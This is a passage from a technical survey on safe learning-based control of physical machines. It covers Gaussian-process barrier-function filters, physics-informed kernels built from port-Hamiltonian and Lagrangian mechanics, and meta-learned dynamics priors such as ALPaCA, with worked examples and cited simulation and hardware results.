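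In the car example, suppose that before any data the margins are 2.5 for a and 1 for b. The predicted effect of braking is 2, less than its margin of 2.5, so the test fails. At 10 m/s the filter can still certify gentle braking when the gap is more than about 41 m. At smaller gaps it cannot certify any input, including the hard braking the car needs.

The test also assumes that the input has no upper limit. With the better estimates in the table, a car whose brakes accept commands only up to 4.8 m/s² would pass the test easily but still have no certified input.

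The simulated system was a cruise controller with two states, speed and gap, following a car that drives at 14 m/s. The simulated car weighed 3,300 kg, and the nominal model assumed half that weight and half the rolling resistance. The filter based on the nominal model broke the safety limit after about seven seconds. Castañeda and colleagues took their first data from such a run, up to the violation. They then drove with the GP filter and stopped each run when the optimization program had no solution, which always happened before the car became unsafe. After seven runs and 189 data points, the filter worked for the whole drive. Stopping a run is easy in simulation, but a real car would still be moving towards the one in front.

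### Collecting the data that the filter needs

Data from ordinary driving mostly cover accelerating and contain little information about how the car brakes. In *Probabilistic Safe Online Learning with Control Barrier Functions* (Castañeda, Choi and colleagues, 2022), the controller therefore monitors λ during the drive. When λ rises close to zero, the controller applies an input in the direction it predicts is safe, in this case braking, and adds the measurement to its data. The car occasionally brakes with nothing nearby, but this gives the controller data on braking before the car needs to brake.

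On the same two-state system, this controller stayed safe throughout with no earlier data. A version that took measurements only at regular intervals could no longer find a solution when the safety limit became active, and the car became unsafe. When the controller started with an informative data set, it never had to brake as a test.

The proof shows that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the system stays in the allowed region for as long as its trajectory exists. It requires λ to be negative at the start, which takes a good nominal model or a few measurements near the starting state. It also assumes that the input affects dh/dt directly and that h is valid for the true system.

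Capone, Cosner and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Safe Control via On-the-Fly Bandit Exploration*, do not require the filter to have a solution at the start. When it has none, their controller tries the input with the highest upper bound on dh/dt, measures the result and updates the GP, repeating this until the filter has a solution. They prove that if the controller samples fast enough, this happens with high probability before the system leaves the allowed region. The prior model of the dynamics can be zero.

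In simulation, the filter became usable after about six seconds for a two-state cruise controller and two seconds for a ten-state quadrotor, and neither run broke the limit. But the controller took a measurement every 10 microseconds while exploring, and the designers had used ten data points beforehand to fit the kernels. The quadrotor also started with part of its model. In sets of 100 simulations at different sampling rates, some runs failed at the lower rates, although fewer than with random exploration.

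### One output, but just as many inputs

For the Segway, learning the scalar error means learning two functions, a and b. A model of all four states would have eight, but only four would need to be learned, because the physics already gives the rates of change of position and pitch angle. Learning the scalar error also lets the GP put one interval directly on dh/dt, rather than combining the worst cases for several states.

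Both functions still take the full state as input. For a quadrotor with 13 states and four rotors, the learner must estimate five functions of 13 variables. The growth of the information gain depends on the number of inputs, so learning a single output does not remove the main obstacle to scaling. The systems in the experiments with a learned scalar had two or four states. For a ten-state quadrotor, Capone and colleagues used a separate GP for each state derivative.

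Projecting the error onto h can even make it harder to learn. Torrente and colleagues modelled a drone's air resistance with three functions, each of a single speed. If the drone has to avoid a pillar, the scalar error is the component of that force towards the pillar. This component depends on the drone's position and orientation as well as its speed. A learner that models the force does not need to learn this dependence, because ∇h is already known.

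The scalar error is also specific to one h. If the required gap for the car rises from two seconds to three, the error changes from −0.4u + 0.6 to −0.6u + 0.9. The engineer can recompute the measurements from recorded trajectories, but the old data may contain little from the states where a new limit matters. For switching systems, *Learning Piecewise Residuals of Control Barrier Functions* (2024) learns a separate error for each mode of the machine. *Model-Assisted Probabilistic Safe Adaptive Control With Meta-Bayesian Learning* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2023) starts from a prior learned on similar tasks.

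### The barrier has to be valid already

Engineers normally design h on the nominal model and assume that it also works for the real machine. Taylor and colleagues argue that it does if the real machine can act on its states in the same way as the model, but this argument can fail when the input is limited. Suppose the car's brakes accept commands up to 9 m/s². To keep a two-second gap at the boundary, the car must slow at v/2. The nominal model can do this at speeds up to 18 m/s, but the real car only up to 15 m/s. Between those speeds, the filter has no safe input, even with perfect knowledge of a and b. Capone and colleagues make a slightly stronger assumption, that some input always satisfies the inequality with a margin. So although their prior on the dynamics is zero, their method still relies on substantial knowledge of the system through h.

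The choice of h is harder when the control affects it only indirectly. If the limit were z ≥ 0, then dh/dt would be −v, which does not contain the braking command, so the filter would need a second derivative. *Learning High-Order Control Barrier Functions for Safety-Critical Control with Gaussian Processes* (2024) extends the cone program and its feasibility conditions to such limits.

More recent methods learn the dynamics instead of the scalar. *Online Learning-Enhanced High Order Adaptive Safety Control* (2025) fits the residual directly to states and inputs, which avoids differentiating h numerically and lets the residual change over time. It improved the safety of a 38-gram quadrotor in turbulent wind of 18 km/h. *Neural Barriers* (2026) adds a safety guarantee at a chosen confidence level if a known bound on the residual's prediction error holds with that probability.

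Other work requires less from the designer. *Robust Koopman Control Barrier Filters for Safe Actor-Critic Reinforcement Learning* (2026) replaces the hand-derived model with one fitted to data and tightens the barrier inequality by a margin to account for the model's error. If no input satisfies the tightened inequality, the filter relaxes it, and the paper does not treat the relaxed condition as a safety certificate. *Learning Reachability-Based Safety Representations for Real-Time Robot Navigation* (2026) trains a neural network to serve as h, so h doesn't have to be designed by hand, but the evidence that the network satisfies the barrier inequality comes from observing the robot's behaviour, not from a proof.

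## Building physical laws into the kernel or network

The learners described so far mostly get their physics from a nominal model and fit the remaining error with a general-purpose smooth kernel. Such a kernel allows almost any smooth function, including ones that break the laws of mechanics. A designer can also use a physical law to restrict which functions the learner considers. For example, a frictionless pendulum can't gain energy by itself, so the designer can rule out every model in which it does. The prior mean can then be zero, because the kernel already encodes the law.

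A linear operation on a Gaussian process (GP), such as taking a derivative or multiplying by a known matrix, produces another GP. The designer can therefore use a GP to model a quantity that follows a simple law, such as energy, and derive the GP for the motion from it.

### From energy to motion

Many mechanical and electrical systems obey the port-Hamiltonian equation

dx/dt = (J − R)∇H(x) + Gu

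H is the Hamiltonian, the system's total energy as a function of its state. J describes how energy moves between the parts of the system and is skew-symmetric, meaning that Jᵀ = −J. R describes friction and other losses and is positive semi-definite, so vᵀRv is never negative. G describes how the inputs act. For a pendulum with angle q, momentum p and damping b, the equation becomes

dq/dt = ∂H/∂p, dp/dt = −∂H/∂q − b ∂H/∂p + u

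Beckers, Seidman and colleagues (2023), in *Gaussian Process Port-Hamiltonian Systems*, put a GP on H. They assume that the designer knows the form of J, R and G, though perhaps not every number in them. If H has mean zero and kernel κ, its gradient is a GP whose kernel consists of the second derivatives of κ, one with respect to each input. For a squared exponential kernel with lengthscale l, the covariance between the slope of H in direction i at x and its slope in direction j at x′ is

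(δᵢⱼ/l² − dᵢdⱼ/l⁴) κ(x, x′), where d = x − x′

and δᵢⱼ is 1 if i = j and 0 otherwise. Multiplying by J − R on both sides gives the kernel for dx/dt:

k(x, x′) = (J − R)(x) [∇∇′κ(x, x′)] (J − R)(x′)ᵀ

The prior mean of dx/dt is just Gu, the effect of the input.

Now draw any function H from this GP and follow its energy along a trajectory. The chain rule gives

dH/dt = ∇HᵀJ∇H − ∇HᵀR∇H + ∇HᵀGu

The first term is zero because a skew-symmetric matrix makes vᵀJv equal to its own negative. The second term can only remove energy, and the third is the power that the inputs supply. The model's energy therefore never rises faster than the inputs supply it. This argument requires only that H has a gradient, so it holds for every sample from the GP, before and after training, and for the posterior mean. A generic GP with a separate function for each state variable lacks this guarantee, and its samples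 can include a pendulum that swings higher every time without a motor.

The learner now has one unknown function instead of one per state variable, although H still takes the whole state as input. Newer versions work with poorer data and cover more kinds of machines. *Learning Dynamics from Input-Output Data with Hamiltonian Gaussian Processes* (Ewering, Herrmann and colleagues, 2025) presents a method that learns without momentum measurements and estimates damping coefficients along with the energy. *Learning Passive Continuous-Time Dynamics with Multistep Port-Hamiltonian Gaussian Processes* (2025) handles noisy trajectories with irregular time steps. *Structure-Aware Spatial Kernels for Gaussian Process Distributed Port-Hamiltonian Systems* (2026) applies the idea to systems described by partial differential equations, such as soft robots.

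The energy balance holds for the model's learned H, even if H differs from the real energy. Suppose a pendulum with a 1 kg mass on a 1 m rod must not swing past 60°. Reaching that angle from the bottom takes 4.9 joules, so a controller could stay safe by keeping the energy below that. If the learned H overestimates the pull of gravity by 20%, the controller will allow 5.9 joules, and the real pendulum can reach 66°. A safety proof therefore still needs an interval around H, even though the learned model satisfies its energy balance exactly.

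### Kernels from Lagrangian mechanics

The Lagrangian L is the kinetic energy minus the potential energy. The Euler–Lagrange equation turns it into the forces on a machine:

d/dt(∂L/∂q̇) − ∂L/∂q = τ

where q now lists the machine's position coordinates, q̇ their velocities and τ the forces or torques. The left side is linear in L, so a GP on L gives a GP on τ.

Evangelisti and Hirche (2022), in *Physically Consistent Learning of Conservative Lagrangian Systems with Gaussian Processes*, use separate GPs for kinetic and potential energy and build in more of the known structure of each. Kinetic energy has the form ½q̇ᵀM(q)q̇, where M is the inertia matrix. M must be positive definite, since otherwise pushing the machine in some direction would accelerate it backwards. Their kernel guarantees the quadratic form, and they bound the probability that the estimated M is not positive definite. They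 also prove that the posterior mean preserves a known equilibrium and that it conserves energy wherever the estimated M is positive definite and the estimated energy is non-negative.

The kernel was tested on a simulated two-link robot arm, starting from estimates of mass and length that were wrong by 50%. With only 25 training points, the learned model helped a standard controller follow its reference path considerably better, even though parts of the path lay outside the region with data. The method assumes exact position measurements and a machine without friction.

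*Structure-Preserving Gaussian Processes Via Discrete Euler-Lagrange Equations* (Ewering, Flaßkamp and colleagues, 2026) removes both the restriction to frictionless machines and the need to measure velocities. It adds a second GP for outside forces, including friction and motor torques. Each data point is three successive positions and the corresponding inputs. The model predicts the next position by solving a discrete version of the Euler–Lagrange equation, which also prevents the simulated energy from drifting. In a 30-second prediction of a frictionless pendulum, the model's energy oscillated around a constant level, as it should, while the energy of a standard GP kept growing.

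How much data the structure saves depends on the comparison. The survey *Control-Oriented System Identification* (2025) reports that a GP without port-Hamiltonian structure needed ten times as many samples as one with it. In simulations of a double pendulum, the Lagrangian model of Ewering and colleagues did at least as well with 100 data points as a standard GP did with 300. With very few data points, the two performed about equally well. This limits the model's value for safe learning, because a safe learner has the least data when it most needs to avoid mistakes. The training data also came from random states across the whole range of angles, which a safe learner could not visit at first.

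### A pendulum with three unknown numbers

A designer who knows the form of the equation of motion can restrict the functions much further. For a pendulum with angle θ, velocity ω and torque u,

dω/dt = w₁ sin θ + w₂ω + w₃u

The three weights depend on the mass, length and friction. *Physics Enhanced Data-Driven Models with Variational Gaussian Processes* (2019) adds such terms one at a time, first the torque divided by the inertia and then gravity, and leaves a GP to fill in the rest. If the equation is complete, nothing else is left to learn. With an independent standard normal prior on each weight, the kernel is

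k(z, z′) = φ(z)ᵀφ(z′), where φ(z) = (sin θ, ω, u)

The information gain γ_n shows how much easier this makes the problem. It is the largest value of ½ ln det(I + K_n/σ_w²) that any choice of n measurements can produce. Write the features of the measurements as the rows of an n × 3 matrix Φ, so that K_n = ΦΦᵀ. A standard identity replaces the n × n determinant with a 3 × 3 one:

det(I + ΦΦᵀ/σ_w²) = det(I + ΦᵀΦ/σ_w²)

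Choose units in which every feature lies between −1 and 1. Each measurement then adds at most 3 to the sum of the three eigenvalues of ΦᵀΦ, so the sum is at most 3n. The determinant is largest when the eigenvalues are equal, which gives

γ_n ≤ (3/2) ln(1 + n/σ_w²)

γ_n therefore grows on the order of (3/2) log n, with one log n for each of the three unknown numbers and a factor of ½ from the definition. With a noise level of 0.1, γ_n is at most 13.8 after 100 measurements and 20.7 after 10,000.

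By comparison, a squared exponential kernel on angle, velocity and torque, each with a range of four lengthscales, gives an information gain of about 62 after just 27 measurements on a grid with three values per axis. The standard bound on the information gain for this kernel grows like (log n)⁴. After 27 measurements, with one output and δ = 0.05, the square root in the multiplier β is at least 11.5 for the squared exponential kernel and at most 5.6 for the pendulum kernel.

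The difference is even larger in states the learner has not visited. Suppose it makes 100 measurements with each feature at either 0.1 or −0.1, which keeps the pendulum within 6° of hanging straight down. If the features vary independently, the pendulum kernel's standard deviation at the corner of the range where all three features equal 1 falls from 1.73 to 0.17. The generic kernel's standard deviation there barely falls, because the corner is more than three lengthscales from the data.

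Data from small swings can certify that large swings are safe only because the designer has assumed that the torque from gravity is proportional to sin θ. Within 6°, sin θ and θ differ by less than 0.2%, so measurements in that range cannot distinguish a pendulum from a linear spring. At 90°, the two differ by 57%. The model's predictions at large angles therefore come from the assumed law, with only their scale set by the data.

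In simulation, Ewering and colleagues found a similar difference between detailed and general physics. When the motor torque left its training range, a Lagrangian model whose force kernel was linear in torque and velocity stayed accurate, while a Lagrangian model with generic kernels and the standard GP both got worse. Explicit features rule out many functions that conservation of energy alone allows. A designer who cannot derive the features may be able to learn them from data on related machines.

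### Forces, symmetries and known equilibria

A designer can use many partial facts that are more specific than a general law but less than a complete equation. For example, the acceleration of a robot with rigid links is the inverse of the mass matrix times the total force. If the designer knows the mass matrix, a GP on the unknown forces gives a GP on the acceleration. Rath, Geist and Trimpe proposed GP force priors for rigid-body dynamics in 2021.

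*Neural Networks with Physics-Informed Architectures and Constraints for Dynamical Systems Modeling* (2021) does something similar with neural networks and adds the knowledge in four steps:

- the rate of change of position is velocity;
- the mass matrix and Coriolis forces are known, so the networks learn only the actuator and contact forces;
- the Jacobian, which converts contact forces into forces on the joints, is also known;
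- the contact forces obey inequality constraints. A floor can push a foot up, for instance, but can't pull it down.

The average prediction error on simulated robots fell as the networks received more of this knowledge. But even with physical structure built in, Lagrangian and Hamiltonian networks often learn physically inconsistent models, especially from the limited and noisy data of real systems, as *Learning Physically Consistent Lagrangian Control Models Without Acceleration Measurements* (Laiche and Boudaoud, 2025) reports. The paper proposes a training objective that improves consistency in simulation and on hardware.

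Ahmadi and El Khadir (2020), in *Learning Dynamical Systems with Side Information*, fit polynomial models to a few noisy trajectories and add whatever else the designer knows (the side information) as constraints. They identify six types of side information that keep the fitting problem convex, so a computer can reliably find the best model.

For example, a pendulum's acceleration can be modelled as a cubic polynomial in angle, velocity and torque, which has 20 coefficients. A pendulum and its mirror image obey the same law, so reversing the signs of all three inputs must reverse the sign of the acceleration. This symmetry removes the constant and the six quadratic terms, leaving 13 coefficients. At a known equilibrium the polynomial must be zero, which gives one linear equation in the coefficients. Monotonicity, such as more torque never producing less acceleration, requires a derivative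 to be non-negative over a whole region, which amounts to infinitely many inequalities. Sum-of-squares optimisation replaces these with a finite condition.

A kernel can also include symmetry, which helps safe exploration. In the one-setting SafeOpt example, a trial on the right extended the safe set only on that side. If the designer had known that the score was symmetric around the seed and built this into the kernel, the same trial would have extended the safe set on both sides.

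### Kernels for tuning a controller

When the learner tunes a controller, the unknown function is the score, and control theory predicts its shape. Take a system with one state, x(k+1) = x(k) + u(k), and the controller u = −Kx. Suppose the cost is the sum of x² + u² over all steps, starting from x = 1. For gains between 0 and 2 the sum is

cost(K) = (1 + K²) / (1 − (1 − K)²)

and outside that range the system is not stable. The cost falls from 50 at K = 0.01 to 10 at K = 0.05, but between K = 0.5 and K = 0.7 it stays within 4% of its minimum of 1.62. A standard kernel assumes the same smoothness everywhere. A lengthscale short enough for the steep part wastes trials on the flat part, and a longer one underestimates how suddenly the controller can fail.

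This cost is an example of the linear-quadratic regulator (LQR), a standard control problem. *On the Design of LQR Kernels for Efficient Controller Learning* (Marco, Hennig and colleagues, 2017) builds two kernels for one-state systems that use this structure but can still adapt to data. In simulations of uncertain linear and nonlinear systems, the LQR kernels led to better controllers than common kernels did. The study was about efficient learning and did not guarantee that the trials would be safe. A safe tuner would benefit greatly from knowing where the steep part lies, but that depends on the real system, which the designer does not know exactly.

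### From a consistent model to a safe machine

Most of these studies show better predictions or tuning. Evangelisti and Hirche's proofs apply to the learned model, and Ewering and colleagues test only predictions in their 2026 paper. A guarantee for the real machine also has to account for the difference between the machine and the learned model.

Beckers (2023), in *Data-driven Bayesian Control of Port-Hamiltonian Systems*, does this for stability. His controller cancels the dynamics that the GP predicts and replaces them with dynamics the designer wants, which have an energy H_d that is lowest at the target state and a damping matrix R_d. The model's error η remains, so the desired energy changes at the rate

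dH_d/dt = −∇H_dᵀR_d∇H_d + ∇H_dᵀη

If the damping term is at least as large as the error term for every η within the GP's intervals, H_d cannot rise. The target is then a stable equilibrium with probability at least 1 − p, where p is the probability that the intervals fail to contain the true value somewhere in the region. A machine that starts with a low enough H_d also stays in a bounded region around the target.

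The condition is hard to meet close to the target. As ∇H_d shrinks, the damping term falls quadratically, while the error term falls only linearly. With bounded damping, the condition can hold all the way to the target only if the GP's uncertainty vanishes there, which does not happen with noisy data. The proof also takes the data set as given and does not cover how to collect it safely. *Physics-informed Learning for Passivity-based Tracking Control* (2025) derives conditions for a controller that uses the same kind of model to follow a moving reference.

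*Physics-informed Gaussian Processes as Linear Model Predictive Controller with Constraint Satisfaction* (Tebbe, Besginow and Lange-Hegermann, 2025) uses a GP that keeps the structure of the system's differential equation, and finds planned trajectories that respect safety limits by sampling. The plan is guaranteed to respect the limits only at a grid of time points, and the guarantee does not extend to a system whose equation differs from the one in the kernel.

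### When the law leaves something out

Suppose a designer assumes a frictionless pendulum and uses only the features sin θ and u, but friction adds −0.3ω to the real acceleration. In the same units as before, the missing term reaches a magnitude of 0.3 at full speed, and no choice of the two weights can reproduce it. If velocity is uncorrelated with the two features, the learner will still estimate both weights correctly, so the weights won't reveal the friction.

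The model's intervals still shrink as it collects data. With a noise level of 0.1, δ = 0.05 and B = 1, the widest interval is about ±0.39 after four balanced measurements, which is wide enough to cover the missing friction. After 100 measurements it is ±0.09, and at full speed the interval misses the true value by a wide margin. More data can't correct this error because the model's set of functions doesn't include the friction. A learner with a generic kernel would have been slower, but it could have learned the friction.

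The designer can widen the set again by adding a damping matrix or a GP for outside forces. But a flexible force model can absorb part of the energy, because adding any function Φ(q) to the Lagrangian and subtracting its gradient from the force leaves every trajectory unchanged. Ewering and colleagues several times saw their model learn the kinetic plus the potential energy as its Lagrangian, which makes its Hamiltonian the kinetic minus the potential energy. The model still predicted well, but this Hamiltonian is lowest when the pendulum stands upright, so a controller that used it as a safety certificate would treat the most dangerous position as the safest. Restricting the force kernel to terms linear in torque and velocity prevented this error. That restriction is another physical assumption, and it fails for dry friction, which is nearly constant at any speed.

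A more flexible kernel can also be more accurate. On a simulated oscillator with two resting positions, the generic Lagrangian kernel predicted better than the physics-based one, possibly because it had fewer parameters to fit or could represent more functions. Contact is harder for both kernels to model, because the force changes abruptly when a foot meets the floor and a smooth kernel spreads the change over neighbouring states. If the true function lies outside the set that the kernel can approximate, more data will bring the model closer only to the best function in that set.

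## Dynamics models meta-learned from related systems

The designer of a pendulum controller can write down the features in the pendulum's equation of motion, such as sin θ. The right features may be unknown for a robot carrying an unfamiliar load or a drone in gusty wind, but there may be recordings of the same machine with other loads or in other winds. Meta-learning uses these recordings to find suitable features, and a prior over their weights, before the machine encounters the new load or wind.

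Every version of the machine obeys

x(k+1) = f(x(k), u(k)) + g(x(k), u(k), ξ) + w(k)

The nominal model f is the same for all versions. The residual g also depends on ξ, which stands for whatever differs between versions, such as the mass of the payload. ξ is unobserved and stays fixed while the machine works with one payload. The measurements only need to be grouped by version.

### Training the prior and updating it

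Harrison and two colleagues developed an algorithm for this called ALPaCA (Adaptive Learning for Probabilistic Connectionist Architectures). As Harrison, Sharma and Pavone (2018) describe in *Meta-Learning Priors for Efficient Online Bayesian Regression*, it models an unknown function, here output i of the residual, as

gᵢ(x, u) = θᵢᵀφ(x, u)

where φ is a neural network with D outputs, the features, and θᵢ is a vector of D coefficients. All versions of the machine share the network and differ only in their coefficients. The prior on θᵢ is a normal distribution with mean θ̄₀ and covariance σ²Λ₀⁻¹, where σ² is the noise variance. The matrix Λ₀ is large in directions in which the versions hardly differ.

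During offline training, the algorithm picks one version at random and cuts its recording at a random point. It updates the prior with the data before the cut, as it would on a new machine, and checks how much probability the updated model gives to the data after the cut. It then adjusts θ̄₀, Λ₀ and the network's weights to raise that probability. Because the cut often comes early, this training favours models that predict well from a few measurements and are suitably uncertain about the rest. When Harrison and colleagues trained the network without these updates on a family of sine waves, the model became confident after a few measurements, but its predictions were wrong.

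On the new machine the network stays fixed, and only the distribution over the coefficients changes. Let the rows of Φ be the features at the t inputs tried so far, and let y list the measured residuals for one output. Then, dropping the index i,

Λ_t = Λ₀ + ΦᵀΦ

θ̄_t = Λ_t⁻¹(Λ₀θ̄₀ + Φᵀy)

At a new input z, the model predicts θ̄_tᵀφ(z), and the variance of the next measurement is σ²(1 + φ(z)ᵀΛ_t⁻¹φ(z)), where the 1 accounts for noise. This is ordinary Bayesian linear regression, so the update is exact and needs no gradient steps. A computer can also apply it one measurement at a time. With φ for the features at the latest input,

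Λ_t⁻¹ = Λ_{t−1}⁻¹ − (Λ_{t−1}⁻¹φ)(Λ_{t−1}⁻¹φ)ᵀ / (1 + φᵀΛ_{t−1}⁻¹φ)

The work per measurement grows with D² and does not depend on how many measurements came before.

### An update with two features

Suppose there are two features, the prior mean is θ̄₀ = (1, 0), Λ₀ is the identity matrix and the noise has standard deviation 1. At the first input the features are (1, 1), so the model predicts 1. The measurement is 4. The update gives

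Λ₁ = [2 1; 1 2], Λ₁⁻¹ = ⅓ [2 −1; −1 2]

θ̄₁ = Λ₁⁻¹ ((1, 0) + 4·(1, 1)) = Λ₁⁻¹ (5, 4) = (2, 1)

where a semicolon separates the rows of a matrix. The prediction at this input rises from 1 to 3, and its standard deviation, leaving out the noise, falls from 1.41 to 0.82.

At an input with features (3, 3), the prediction rises from 3 to 9 and the standard deviation falls from 4.24 to 2.45, even if that input is far from the first one. At an input with features (1, −1), neither changes, even if the machine is in nearly the same state as at the first input. The learned features determine which inputs count as similar, whereas a squared exponential kernel uses the distance between them.

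The prior can also link the coefficients. If two coefficients each have variance 1 and a correlation of 0.9 across the training machines, a measurement with features (1, 0) lowers the variance of the second coefficient from 1 to about 0.6, even though the second feature was zero. This is useful if the correlation also holds for the new machine, but otherwise the learner becomes too confident about a coefficient it has not measured.

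### The number of unknowns

A GP over all the states and inputs of a quadrotor would have to cover 17 dimensions. With 32 learned features, the online learner has to find 32 numbers per output, and it would still be 32 if the machine had 50 state variables. The information gain shows the same thing. If every feature lies between −1 and 1 and the coefficients have independent priors with variance 1, the determinant argument for the pendulum gives

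γ_n ≤ (D/2) ln(1 + n/σ²)

which does not contain the number of states.

The number of outputs still grows with the number of states. A robot with six states and 32 features per output has 192 coefficients, although the computer can treat them as six separate problems of 32. The number of states also affects offline training, because the network has to learn features that work over the whole range of states, which is possible only if the recordings cover that range.

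Harrison and colleagues tested ALPaCA in simulation on a pendulum with varying mass and length and on a 12-dimensional hopping robot with varying foot friction and torso size. Its predictions improved quickly over the first few measurements. On the sine waves, ALPaCA produced a good estimate nearly everywhere from a single measurement, while a GP with a squared exponential kernel improved only near its data.

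However, that GP had learned nothing from the other sine waves. Wu (2020), in *ALPaCA vs. GP-based Prior Learning*, made a fairer comparison, in which the GPs also learned their priors from related tasks. Wu proved that ALPaCA is itself a GP, with kernel σ²φ(z)ᵀΛ₀⁻¹φ(z′), and that under mild assumptions both methods train their priors towards the same objective. The methods then differ only in their kernels. On two synthetic data sets and one from the calibration of a free-electron laser, ALPaCA was faster, but GPs with more flexible kernels, such as the squared exponential, gave better results. Some of ALPaCA's advantage over ordinary GPs therefore comes from the related data, which a GP can also use.

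### Exploring before the task

Lew, Sharma and colleagues (2020), in *Safe Active Dynamics Learning and Control*, used ALPaCA in a controller that has to move a robot to a goal without hitting obstacles or exceeding its speed limits. They proved a bound on the coefficients that holds at all times at once. With probability at least 1 − δ, for every output i,

‖θᵢ − θ̄_t‖ ≤ σ (√(2 ln(√(det Λ_t / det Λ₀) / δᵢ)) + √(ρ χ²_D(1 − δᵢ)))

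Here ‖a‖ is √(aᵀΛ_t a), δᵢ is δ divided by twice the number of outputs, and ρ is the largest eigenvalue of Λ₀ divided by the smallest eigenvalue of Λ_t. The coefficients that satisfy this bound form an ellipsoid around θ̄_t, and the ellipsoid usually shrinks as data come in.

The two terms correspond to those in the usual GP multiplier. The logarithm of √(det Λ_t / det Λ₀) is the information gained from the measurements so far. The other term replaces the norm bound B. The quantity χ²_D(1 − δᵢ) is the level that the sum of D squared standard normal variables exceeds with probability δᵢ. For six outputs, 32 features and δ = 0.1, the square root of this quantity is about 7.4. The designer does not have to guess this number, because training has already scaled the prior to the differences between versions.

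The proof needs three assumptions:

- there is a starting region and a simple controller that keeps the robot inside it, whatever the payload;
- for every payload, some choice of coefficients reproduces the residual exactly at all allowed states and inputs;
- the prior is calibrated, meaning that for each output the true coefficients of a randomly drawn payload lie in the prior's ellipsoid with probability at least 1 − δᵢ.

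The first assumption provides the safe seed, and the other two concern the quality of the offline training. Lew and colleagues also outline how to replace the exact fit with one that allows a bounded error, which would make the ellipsoids larger.

To plan a movement, the controller draws many coefficient vectors from the ellipsoids, simulates the planned inputs with each, and computes the smallest convex region containing the simulated states at each step. It accepts a plan only if all these regions stay clear of the obstacles and within the limits.

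Each simulation uses the same coefficients throughout, which makes the regions much smaller. Suppose a robot with a mass between 25 and 60 kg starts at rest, pushes forward with 0.15 newtons for ten seconds, then brakes with the same force for another ten. It ends at rest whatever its mass. A method that takes the worst case at each step separately would allow the robot to be light while it speeds up and heavy while it brakes, or the reverse, so it would have to plan for a final speed of up to 0.035 m/s in either direction.

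The controller first looks for a plan that reaches the goal safely for every coefficient vector it has drawn. If it finds none, it plans an exploratory movement that passes through the states where predictions are most uncertain and ends back in the starting region. It then updates the coefficients and tries again. An exploratory plan always exists, because the robot can use the simple controller to stay where it is. If an obstacle blocks the only path to the goal, the robot keeps exploring near its starting region and remains safe with probability at least 1 − δ, however long it explores.

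### How often the robot broke a limit

Lew and colleagues tested the controller in simulation on a robot arm with three joints and on a free-flyer, a robot that moves in a plane like a small spacecraft. Both systems have six states. The free-flyer's payload changed its inertia, its centre of mass and its total mass, which could range from 25 to 60 kg. The nominal model used a total mass of 35 kg. With 32 features per output and δ = 0.1, the robot usually made two or three exploratory movements before heading for the goal.

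They ran 250 random trials at each of two noise levels. One comparison controller used the learned features but planned with the average coefficients as if they were exact. Another replaced the learned features with 128 random Fourier features, a standard set of generic waves. A trial succeeded if the robot reached the goal and satisfied every constraint on the way.

| Controller | Hit an obstacle, low noise | Hit an obstacle, high noise | Success, low noise | Success, high noise |
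|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | 2.4% | 7.6% | 93.2% | 90.0% |
| Average coefficients only | 60.4% | 41.2% | 19.6% | 37.2% |
| Generic features | 16.0% | 16.0% | 59.6% | 54.4% |

Including the trials in which the robot exceeded another state limit brings the full method's violation rate to at most 4.8% with low noise and 8.4% with high noise. The theorem guarantees a success rate of at least 90% if the goal eventually becomes safely reachable, and the high-noise result just meets this bound. With 250 trials, the true success rate could be a few points lower.

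At low noise, raising δ from 0.1 to 0.5 left the success rate at 93.2%, which suggests that the multiplier is not the main cause of the remaining failures. Lew and colleagues suspect that most of them came from the planner. A finite number of simulations can miss the most extreme movement, so the computed regions are slightly too small. The sampling method has no guarantee for a finite number of samples, so the theorem does not fully cover the controller they ran.

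The other two rows show what the learned prior contributes. With good features but no allowance for uncertainty, the robot collided with obstacles in about half of the trials. With generic features, it still hit obstacles in 16% of trials, even though the prior over the coefficients was calibrated and the planner accounted for uncertainty. Lew and colleagues attribute this to features that could not express the true residual. The robot made only one exploratory movement per trial, so its estimated uncertainty was already low after that movement, even though the model did not fit. The pendulum model that left out friction failed in the same way.

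They also built the free-flyer as a 16 kg robot that floats on air bearings over a granite table. They trained the features in simulation, with masses from 8 to 40 kg and an unknown force to represent a slight tilt of the table. In the run they describe in most detail, the robot first drifted with almost no thrust, which revealed the tilt. Two stronger manoeuvres then revealed the robot's inertia, and it reached the goal without breaking a constraint. A controller that planned with the average coefficients collided with obstacles. In some other runs, the robot kept exploring within its starting region and did not reach the goal, for example because noise and differences between the simulation and the real table led the model to adapt incorrectly.

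### Checking the prior on other machines

Lew and colleagues point out that a designer can check both training assumptions on held-out data before the robot is deployed. To check calibration, the designer must hold out all the data from some versions of the machine, because thousands of measurements with one payload test only one set of coefficients. With six outputs and δ = 0.1, each prior ellipsoid may miss the true coefficients for at most 0.83% of payloads. To be 95% confident that the ellipsoid for one output meets this limit, a designer would have to test about 360 random payloads without a miss.

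That is easy in a simulator, which can generate a new payload in seconds. A company with recordings from 20 drones cannot check calibration as strictly and has to trust the Gaussian shape of the prior far beyond what its data can confirm. Harrison and colleagues say their paper largely leaves open how many related systems the training needs and how to keep the model from overfitting to them.

The guarantee is also an average over payloads. If the prior misses 0.5% of them, the assumption still holds, but a robot carrying one of those payloads has no protection, and repeating the trial does not help. The guarantee does not apply to payloads outside the training range.

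A payload that changes during the task violates the assumption that ξ is fixed. Lew and colleagues suggest handling this case with the approach in *Continuous Meta-Learning without Tasks* (2019), but note that a safety guarantee would need a new analysis.

### Adapting the safety condition

ALPaCA can also learn the scalar error in the safety condition of a barrier function. Wang and colleagues train features and a prior for this error on earlier tasks and use the lower end of the interval in the safety filter. Their theorem relies on the same two assumptions about features and calibration. Their method allows the error to depend on the state but not on the control input, so it would not cover the car with weak brakes.

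They tested it on a simulated point that moves in a plane past circular obstacles while a disturbance of unknown strength pushes it off course. In the first experiment, the network had ten features and trained on 20 earlier tasks with 30 measurements each. The new task began with 20 measurements from a trajectory already known to be safe. Without further data, the meta-learned filter let the point pass closer to the obstacle than did a GP without a meta-learned prior or a filter that assumed the worst possible disturbance. With ten further measurements a second, the point moved almost as if the controller knew the disturbance exactly. In a course with three obstacles, only the meta-learned filter of the three found a way through without further data.

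In this experiment, all disturbances had the same shape and differed only in strength, which ranged from 0.5 to 2.5. With only one unknown number, they were easy to represent with ten features. Wang and colleagues considered the multiplier from their theorem too conservative and used 1.96 instead. For ten features and a failure probability of 5%, the theorem's multiplier is at least 6.7 before any data is collected. The experiments show that a learned prior can make a filter less cautious, but the proof does not cover the intervals that the filter used.

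The earlier tasks have to be safe as well. Wang and colleagues planned safe trajectories for all of them in advance, and suggest human supervision or accurate simulators for real machines.

### Adapting to wind in flight

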